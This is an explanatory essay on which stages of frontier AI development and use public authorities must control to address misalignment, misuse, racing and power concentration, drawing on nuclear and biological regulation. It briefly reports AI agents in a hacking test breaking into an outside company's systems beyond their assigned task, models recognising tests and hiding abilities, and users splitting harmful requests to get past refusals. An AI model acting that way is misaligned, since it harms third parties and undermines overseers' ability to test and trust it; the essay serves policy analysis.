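# Which stage of AI development and use must safety oversight control for each kind of risk?

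## The stages of an AI system's life and the four risks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Companies first gather computing power, then train the model, use it themselves, release it to others, and keep it running while people use it. A public authority can carry out inspections, set conditions or impose bans at any of these stages, and it can often have authority over one stage without having it over the others.

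People want governments to oversee AI for different reasons. Some fear that a model will act against its makers' intentions (misalignment), others that criminals will exploit a model that works as designed (misuse). Others worry that developers will skimp on safety to stay ahead of each other (racing), or that whoever controls the most powerful systems will escape everyone else's control (power concentration). These harms start at different points in a model's life, so one kind of authority, acting at one stage, may not suit them all.

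### From chips to everyday use

Suppose a company wants to build a frontier model called Heron. It first needs computing power, or "compute", which comes from many thousands of specialised chips that the company buys or rents from a cloud provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders can observe quite a lot at this stage, because the chips must come from a supplier and a data centre needs land and a grid connection. But they can't tell from outside the data centre whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Everything is still reversible, because no model exists yet and the company can sell the chips or use them for other work.

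Training comes next and has two main parts. In the first, pretraining, Heron starts as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Pretraining produces a file of these weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

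Heron acquires its abilities through training rather than hand-written code, and nobody can simply read them off the weights afterwards. During training, the company's engineers watch the error fall and can test intermediate copies, while outsiders see little beyond the electricity use. The company can undo the training by stopping the run and deleting the weights, but it loses the money it has spent.

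The second part is reinforcement learning. The company has the pretrained model attempt tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, many times each. A grader scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from this kind of later training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. An authority that looked only at pretraining would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

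Reinforcement learning can also have a new kind of irreversible effect. The model may already be running commands on computers, sometimes with access to outside systems, and deleting its weights wouldn't undo what it has done on somebody else's server. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its model GPT-6 Astra for release, reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve the isolation, network controls and monitoring of its training systems. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

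Once Heron works, the company's own staff use it first. They test it, write code with it, and may well use it to help build its successor. Outsiders know least about this stage. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after internal tests of Astra it could no longer rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. Roughly, that means finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra launched almost four weeks later, and the public knew of the finding before then because OpenAI had published it. OpenAI has also written that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company can still withdraw the model at this stage, provided nobody has stolen the weights and the model has not already done damage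 outside the company.

The company can release Heron in two ways. It can offer Heron as a service and keep the weights on its own servers, where it can log or refuse users' requests, close accounts and give some users more access than others. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers and outside developers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. The company can instead publish the weights, which is called an open-weight release. Anyone can then copy Heron, run it unobserved and alter it, and the company can't call it back.

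The last stage is everyday use. Firms build Heron into their products, and people ask it for things that its makers never thought of. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, describes the risks at this stage as shifting from building the model to monitoring and managing its use in the real world. If the company runs Heron as a service, it sees the traffic but usually not the purpose behind it, and victims or the police may be the first to see the harm. The company can cut off a user or withdraw a function, but that doesn't undo damage already done.

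Real development is less orderly than Heron's, so the stages are better thought of as kinds of activity than as periods in a fixed order. OpenAI was holding back training runs for future versions of Astra in the same weeks that it was preparing the current version for release, and a developer can train a released model further at any time.

### Four harms and where each first appears

*Path to Astra* separates two ways in which a model with strong hacking skills could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorized actions with no malicious person involved. OpenAI adds that the second risk exists during internal development as well as after release. A rule that takes effect only at release therefore comes too late to prevent unauthorized actions during development, though it is mostly in time to prevent malicious use.

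Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing a test of hacking skills compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later simulated the situation, including tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pursued those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. Misalignment arises in training, and it can harm outsiders while the company is still testing the model, before any release.

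In a case of misuse, the model does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm. For example, a criminal gang might subscribe to Heron and ask for a program to break into a hospital's network. If Heron refuses, the gang might split the job into small requests that look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this tactic still sometimes works, and that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The harm normally first appears at release, because the gang gets access then, but a thief who copies the weights or a corrupt employee could cause it at an earlier stage.

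Racing means that developers or states cut safety work, or build faster, because they fear that others will get ahead. Suppose Heron's makers have planned eight weeks of safety tests, but in the third week they learn that a rival will launch within the month, so they stop testing and release Heron. The damage shows up at release, but the pressure begins at the first stage, when the company decides how many chips to order and how soon, and it can shorten the work at every later stage. OpenAI's two-week pause is evidence that a developer can slow down on its own for a while. It's much weaker evidence about how long a developer would keep going slowly if its competitors didn't slow down too.

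Power concentration means that a small group gains control which others can no longer check. The cases are still hypothetical. For example, a president might obtain command of Heron before its release and have thousands of copies do the work of police analysts, auditors and military planners. Human officials can refuse an unlawful order or leak it to a newspaper, but that check disappears if the copies just carry the order out. This harm doesn't require a release, so it can first appear at the stage of internal use. A wide release might even reduce it, since rivals and critics would then have the same system. Preventing power concentration is therefore in tension with preventing misuse, because keeping a dangerous capability among a few trusted people is a sensible precaution against criminals but also, in a small way, concentrates power.

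### Which stages existing rules cover

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares three prominent frameworks for governing AI, none of which maps directly onto the stages of development. The risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, is organised by function; the European Union's AI Act, by risk and role; and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as a management cycle.

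The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, used a language model to identify which of six stages of an AI system's life each document in the AGORA archive covers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains the archive, which contains AI-related laws, proposals, standards and similar texts. The six stages come from the OECD and run from planning and design to operation and monitoring. Risks came up most often in connection with the last two stages, deployment and operation, and much less often with the collection and processing of data. Risks specific to frontier AI tended to come up rarely or at only a few stages. The group concludes that current governance favours controls late in a system's life over early intervention.

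That is probably right as a broad tendency, though the evidence is rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the team picked the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that most of its more than 1,000 documents come from the United States, that a systematic validation is still under way, and that readers should treat the patterns as indicative. learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a second-hand summary of the April 2026 results, reports that the language model has trouble telling deployment from operation and tends to mark too many stages. Confusing those two would not overturn the main finding, since both are late stages, but marking too many stages makes the comparison between stages less precise. The OECD's six stages also leave out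 acquiring compute and a company's internal use of an unreleased model, so the analysis can't show how much attention lawmakers have given to either.

A related count bears more directly on the four risks. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same classifications for 684 federal documents, both enacted and merely proposed, from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. They recorded whether a document mentions a risk at all and whether it sets out measures against it in some detail. Their categories are not quite the four risks as defined above, but the nearest ones give this picture:

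| Risk | Nearest category in Hung and colleagues | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 10 |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Racing | Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Power concentration | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |

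Racing gets by far the most mentions, but only about one in six of the documents that mention it does much to address it. Power concentration gets almost no coverage, but the figure exaggerates the neglect because AGORA typically leaves out laws that apply to everyone and don't refer to AI. Most of the existing checks on concentrated power, such as constitutional limits and competition law, are of that kind. Hung and colleagues caution that thin coverage in these documents doesn't prove that a risk lacks governance.

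### Three kinds of centralization

People who propose or attack "centralized" control of AI may mean any of three arrangements. Under centralized oversight, one body sets and enforces the rules. Under centralized development, one body builds the models. Under centralized use, one body commands what the models do. In aviation, for example, a regulator certifies aircraft designs and can ground an unsafe fleet, but competing manufacturers build the aircraft and competing airlines fly them. A country could centralize development by allowing only one manufacturer, and still have many airlines. Or it could centralize use by putting every aircraft under the orders of one ministry, whoever built it.

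A single national AI project, with a monopoly on frontier models and the government as its only customer, would combine all three. Someone might support such a project because they fear misalignment, even though that fear justifies only the first. An arrangement that makes misuse or racing less likely could also make power concentration worse if it gives one group both the strongest model and command of it.

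For each of the four harms, we need to settle which stage a public authority must control to prevent it, and how much central power that control brings. Developers increasingly combine safeguards at several stages so that the failure of one does less damage, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, finds that this strengthens protection against misuse. This can give a company good reason to put safeguards at every stage, but it doesn't mean that a government must control every stage.

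## How to decide which stage a risk requires controlling

A stage is *required* for a given risk if no set of controls that leaves the stage out reduces the risk to an acceptable level. This test is stricter than asking whether a control would help. Almost any control at any stage reduces some risk a little, so a public authority that asked only whether each one would help would end up wanting all of them. Someone who claims that preventing misuse requires authority over training must therefore show that the best available combination of controls on computing power, internal use, release and everyday use would still allow too much misuse, not just that supervising training would prevent some.

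A stage can therefore be useful without being required. If checks on users already keep the misuse of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, below the acceptable level, a test before release may still be an easy precaution, but a government can't defend it by claiming that no other control would be enough. An authority also doesn't have to control a risk at the stage where the risk begins. For example, the pressure to race begins when a company orders its chips, but if a rule on testing before release stopped the company from cutting its tests short, the number of chips it had ordered wouldn't matter much.

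Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the right amount is rarely zero, because holding back AI has downsides too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a rough calculation in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He supposes that safe superintelligence would remove two background risks: the ordinary risk of death, about 0.75% per person per year, and a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster from causes other than AI. On those assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet that threshold. He also warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety before development can continue.

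The answer also depends on which controls the authority considers, including some outside AI development and use. For example, a firm that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker had help from a model. Leaving out such measures makes control at every stage of AI development seem more necessary than it is. A company's voluntary safeguards count too, but only as far as the authority can rely on the company to keep them.

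### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that criminals try to put Heron to 1,000 dangerous uses in a year (all figures here are invented). Before release, the company tests which harmful tasks Heron will carry out and trains it to refuse those it finds, which stops 50% of the dangerous uses. The company then offers Heron only as a service and checks who its customers are and what they do. This access control stops 90% of the rest.

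| Controls on Heron | Dangerous uses stopped | Dangerous uses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release test only | 500 | 500 |
| Access control only | 900 | 100 |
| Both | 950 | 50 |

If the test stops a share *t* and the access control stops a share *c* of whatever reaches it, the share remaining is (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*), here 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%. If society can tolerate at most 5%, and nobody can improve either control or add another, both stages are required, because the test alone would leave 50% and the access control alone would leave 10%.

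Now the company publishes Heron's weights. Criminals run their own copies without the access control, so 50% of the dangerous uses remain, ten times as many as before. To restore the old level, the release test would have to stop 95% of them, which means missing only one dangerous use in twenty instead of one in two. If the best possible test stops 80%, then 200 uses remain. The authority must then either keep the access control, which means keeping the weights unpublished, or find another control elsewhere.

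Better technology could also make a stage unnecessary. If customer checks could stop 95% by themselves, the release test would no longer be required. If either control could reach 95% alone, neither stage would be required, but the authority would still need one of the two. It therefore can't assume that all the stages that aren't required can be given up together.

The multiplication is exact if the 90% was measured on uses that had already got past the release test. More likely, each safeguard was measured by itself. Multiplying then assumes that uses which get past the test are no more likely than others to get past the access control. They often are more likely, because a request that looks innocent can get past both. Suppose the access control, measured on all 1,000 attempts, misses 100, and all 100 are among the 500 that the test also misses. Then 100 dangerous uses remain, which is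 twice the calculated number and the same as if there were no release test. The count also treats all dangerous uses alike, when one successful biological attack could easily do more harm than the other 49 combined.

### Four criteria

Nobody can fill in that table for a real model with much confidence, so an authority has to judge the numbers indirectly. It can ask whether anyone could still prevent the harm later, whether the danger is visible at that stage, whether the authority can reach the people involved, and how many harmless activities the control would cover. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, discusses versions of all four questions. It covers seven kinds of actor, from chip makers to end users.

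Preventing harm in advance is arguably most valuable when nobody can undo it afterwards, as when a fake video swings an election. Prevention also matters more when harm happens quickly. An attack on critical infrastructure leaves little time to respond, whereas a biased loan-approval system does its damage slowly, so regulators can correct it and learn from the mistake. But if regulators wait, people are harmed first and then have to seek compensation, often without the money for a lawyer.

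The less context someone needs to recognise a harm, the more visible it is. Producing child sexual abuse material is harmful in any context, so a developer can build a model to refuse every time. Whether a made-up story about a politician is satire or disinformation depends on how it spreads and how people take it, which a developer can't know in advance. A model's knowledge of virology might help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks*, suggests that policymakers ask whether the evidence about a risk will arrive before the risk is locked in. Often it won't, because as a model gets closer to its users, danger tends to become easier to see and harm harder to prevent.

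Reach depends on whom the law can act against. Ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the country's jurisdiction, which rules out anonymous criminals and foreign governments. The law can reach computing power more easily because so few firms supply it. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95% and the manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chips at about 90%, while a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the machines for the most advanced chip-printing process. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer immediately. Reach also requires that somebody would notice a violation. Certainty of punishment deters far more than severity does, so money for monitoring may do more than higher fines.

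The last criterion, how precisely a control can target harmful uses, counts against the same chokepoints. Restricting chips hinders medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development, because all of them use chips. At the point of use, a platform can ban the use of its AI tools for political advertisements without restricting other political speech. But someone has to monitor those particular uses, and smaller firms may lack the money or the motive to do it.

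Preventability, visibility and reach help determine whether a set of controls would work. The number of harmless activities affected matters mainly for choosing among the sets that would work. This is close to what courts consider when they apply a legal test of necessity. A control that affects a great many harmless activities can still be required if nothing narrower is good enough.

### Acting early

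PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, argues in *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* that the later a government intervenes in a model's life, the more risk remains. It ranks controls in four levels, from least protective to most. At level 1, the government regulates use, for instance by banning dangerous instructions, and depends on possibly millions of users to obey. At level 2, it regulates deployment by requiring tests in which people try to break or abuse the model, or by forbidding the release of dangerous models. It then depends only on the developers, but a dangerous model can still exist inside a company, where it could leak or get out of control. At level 3, it regulates training through licences, a limit on the size of training runs, or a requirement to prove safety before training begins. At level 4, it also limits the distribution of specialised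 chips and the publication of new model designs, so that dangerous training becomes very difficult as well as illegal.

The argument about preventability is strong, because an authority that keeps a model from existing also prevents everything the model could have done. The claim about reach is only half right. Chips come from a few firms, but PauseAI puts algorithms on the same level as chips, and algorithms don't have to be manufactured. Carlsmith considers research on algorithms significantly harder to monitor and restrain than computing power. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, he calculates, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

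Visibility is weakest at level 4 because an inspector can learn almost nothing from a shipment of chips about how they will be used. Restrictions at that level also affect more harmless work than restrictions at any other. PauseAI gives a good reason to think that early control can leave less risk than late control. To show that early control is required, it would also have to show that late control leaves too much risk, and whether it does may well differ between misuse and misalignment.

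The think tank Centre for Future Generations argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient. Some dangers appear only after release. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, and researchers have removed a model's safety training with a few examples, for as little as $200. A capable enough model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even if a company decides not to release a dangerous model, it could still get out through theft or accident, as Meta's LLaMA model did. Competition makes these risks worse. The Centre cites a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. The Centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to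 require safety guarantees before development starts.

These arguments support control at different stages. If a model can hide its abilities from a test, or thieves can take it before release, control at release comes too late, which is a reason to start earlier. But a danger that appears only once people use or retrain the model is even harder to foresee before training than at release. The natural remedy is to monitor the model in use, or to keep the weights where outsiders can't retrain them. The Centre asks for safety guarantees before development, when the least is known about the model. A ban on a recognisable type of system, such as agents that plan over long periods, partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to predict what a particular model will do.

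### Acting late

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, because a model often can't tell whether its output will be used for harm. Their example is a phishing email that tells the recipient a deadline is near and asks them to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology.

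Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses stop phishing whoever wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from an account after the fact, which they consider far easier than judging each request as it arrives. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures than to misuse. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of their points but objects to blanket statements. He thinks some safety measures make sense in the model itself, and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

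By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had turned to what governments should do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they object to restrictions on releasing models when these rest on predicted harms, burden companies for what criminals might do, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also call a policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation brittle, because it relies on a single chokepoint. In the invented example, a release test that stops 95% of the 1,000 dangerous uses leaves 50, the same as the two weaker controls together. If the release test fails completely, all 1,000 get through when it is the only control, but 100 get through when there are two. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which includes paying people to report security flaws, using AI to find weaknesses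 in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

This view does better than PauseAI's on visibility and on harmless activities. It also does fairly well on reach, because a spam filter protects its owner without anyone having to find the sender. It is weakest on preventability, because resilience works only against harms for which a defence exists, and Curl and Rozenshtein give nuclear weapons as a case where none does. They favour strengthening defences where possible and regard upstream rules as blunt, but they also find control over computing power more valuable when the authority can't reach the people who would do the harm. They are therefore much less committed to late control than Narayanan and Kapoor are.

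The defences must also be in place, because a defence that nobody has funded doesn't reduce any risk. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, that the American government is bad at the kind of policymaking that resilience needs, and that limits on access to advanced models might help in the short run. Controlling a stage may therefore be necessary only until, for example, hospitals have patched their systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so limits on access may not give hospitals enough time to patch.

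The argument from missing context also applies poorly to misalignment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI had set the task itself, and no customer was hiding a purpose. Better security at Hugging Face might have helped, whoever the attacker was, but OpenAI was better placed than Hugging Face to see what the agents were doing.

### Separating the power to stop from the power to build

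Carlsmith is less concerned with which stage to control than with who should hold the power there. He takes seriously the possibility that misaligned AI could kill everyone, so he wants somebody to be able to halt development. He argues that within one country, a government body could do this without building or controlling any AI. Companies would keep their secrets and go on competing, but before each potentially dangerous step, a company would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe. It could proceed only if the government body approved, and it would need approval again at the next level of capability. Carlsmith compares this body to America's regulators of aircraft and drugs, which don't make the products they regulate.

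Carlsmith is partly answering the policy writer Dean Ball. As Carlsmith reads him, Ball thinks that holding AI back implies centralizing it, because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that aircraft and drug makers need to experiment too, and nobody concludes that there must be only one aircraft maker or one drug maker. That seems right, because regulators can require permission for a dangerous experiment without giving one developer a monopoly on running it.

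A regulator could combine this arrangement with early or late control by demanding a safety case before training, before internal use or before release. Keeping the model out of the regulator's hands makes early control less dangerous, but it doesn't improve visibility, because the regulator still has to judge the model on whatever evidence exists at that stage. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that "safe enough" is extremely hard to define and that developers may tune their models to pass the required tests. The arrangement also doesn't reduce the number of harmless projects that have to wait for approval.

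The body that can approve or stop AI work also keeps some power. Curl and Rozenshtein note that officials with broad authority to cut off computing power could use it against companies the governing party dislikes, and they could abuse approvals in the same way. Carlsmith answers that this power is nothing new, because governments regulate new technologies all the time. That is true, but a veto over AI could be worth far more to a government than a veto over a new drug, so an official might be more tempted to abuse it. The separation is much harder to arrange between rival states, because there is no neutral body that both would trust with their secrets.

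## Which stage nuclear, biological and drug regulation chose to control

In 1946 the American government proposed a neutral body of this kind for atomic energy, which would both run and police the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union refused, and two decades later most governments accepted a narrower arrangement in which inspectors count nuclear material. For biological weapons, governments banned work done for hostile purposes but sent no inspectors. For medicines, American law required one review before human trials and another before sale. These choices depended partly on politics and partly on physical facts about uranium, microbes and pills, and an AI regulator can borrow from these regimes only where similar facts hold.

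### Owning uranium from the mine onwards

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) worked out the American proposal for the State Department. They first looked for a workable system of inspection but gave up on it. Much of the work of making reactor fuel is the same as that of making bomb material, so an inspector would have to judge what a country intended to do with a legal plant. They cite an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and would not know to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

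The board's solution relied on controlling uranium. No other natural substance can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled every later step. The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries would do the rest under licence, including medical and scientific work and running power reactors on fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb. The board estimated that about half of all atomic power could come from such reactors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, also gives the Authority the job of redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work as the technology changes.

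Ownership would have made inspection much easier. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to find out what each mine was for, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The board called the mere opening of an unauthorised mine a "red light". An AI rule could work the same way. If developers needed a licence for any training run above a certain size, an inspector who found an unlicensed run wouldn't have to ask what the model was for. The licensing body wouldn't need to own the chips, although the board would have said that a body without its own laboratories soon won't know what to look for.

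The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept international ownership or management of the dangerous activities and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing supervision afterwards, and he insisted on the veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. A UN commission adopted the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union then vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948. According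 to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American delegate there remarked that Moscow objected to the loss of sovereignty and had not called the plan ineffective.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan had several problems, each enough to make it fail. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end. Any monitoring open enough to reassure the United States would also have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb, and Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister didn't necessarily want an agreement. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about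 whether ownership would have worked as a safeguard. It is better evidence that a state behind in a race won't give up its means of catching up while the leader keeps what it has already built.

### Counting material instead

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, leaves mines, reactors and enrichment plants under national control. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material into bombs. Research, training and power generation remain unrestricted. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers are also unrestricted in practice, as inspectors see only selected facilities that the governments have volunteered. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened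 across 190 states in 2024* notes that the IAEA checks only particular items in those countries.

Inspectors concentrate on material because of how enrichment works. About 0.7% of natural uranium, or 7 atoms in every 1,000, is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which an enrichment plant, usually rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, gradually removes. Starting with 1,000 atoms, the plant has to remove about 860 uranium-238 atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, roughly the level for power reactors. Removing another 105 brings the share to 20%, and removing only 27 more brings it to 90%, a typical level for weapons.

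Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, and the effort needed to separate each atom varies with the level of enrichment, so engineers use a more exact measure called separative work. They give each kilogram of uranium with a share *x* of uranium-235 the value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The work is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the value of the uranium that went in. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units of work. Reaching 5% takes about 137 of those units (71%), and reaching 20% takes about 174 (90%). A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any rule, and an authority that watched only weapons-grade material would get its warning very late.

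The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
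| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same, depending on its form |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These figures are partly a budget decision. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a plutonium bomb can be made with less than 8 kg and that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. An American environmental group argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* for dividing the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, which would put plutonium at 1 kg.

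The system's best-known failure was in Iraq, which had joined the NPT and opened its declared sites to inspectors, who found nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with far wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's board adopted a voluntary supplement, the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can ask to see undeclared places and take environmental samples.

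In North Korea, counting nuclear material exposed a false declaration but did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA scientists analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times over several years. North Korea refused access to two waste sites, announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

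In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections don't explain all of the difference, because American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. Still, controlling nuclear material without controlling the programmes coincided with much slower proliferation than informed people expected.

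### Chips and uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of bomb material. The comparison holds at the first stage of a model's lifecycle, when an authority has only a few chip suppliers to deal with. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the process that produces a model is tangible, though the finished model may not be, in response to the common objection that AI is intangible software.

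Counting nuclear material works as a control only because material can't be in two places. If a thief steals 8 kg of plutonium, enough for about one bomb, the owner can notice that it is gone. Counting doesn't work for AI model weights, because a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place, then make as many further copies as he likes.

There is also no stable significant quantity for AI. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and on bomb designs that change slowly. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, the same AI performance takes an eighth of the computation after two years. An authority that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to lower it to about 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering the same capability, and each reduction would bring more ordinary developers under its control.

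Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it widely. Once a country is certain it can strike back after an attack, more nuclear weapons gain it little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau for AI, which weakens the incentive to sign an agreement. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop others from following them. Countries outside the leading group might well see an AI version of the treaty as a way to keep them behind. Despite these differences, AI oversight could keep some of the nuclear division between international verification and national safety regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of governance regimes, finds this division the clearest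 of all its cases, though it also criticises a system in which the five powers keep weapons that they deny to others.

### Banning a purpose

Biological weapons do not require a scarce material like uranium that regulators could control. The microbes that cause anthrax and plague occur in nature, a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, therefore has no list of forbidden materials or machines. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers pathogens that nobody has invented yet and leaves medical research free, but an inspector could see a violation and not recognise it.

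The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly built up a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

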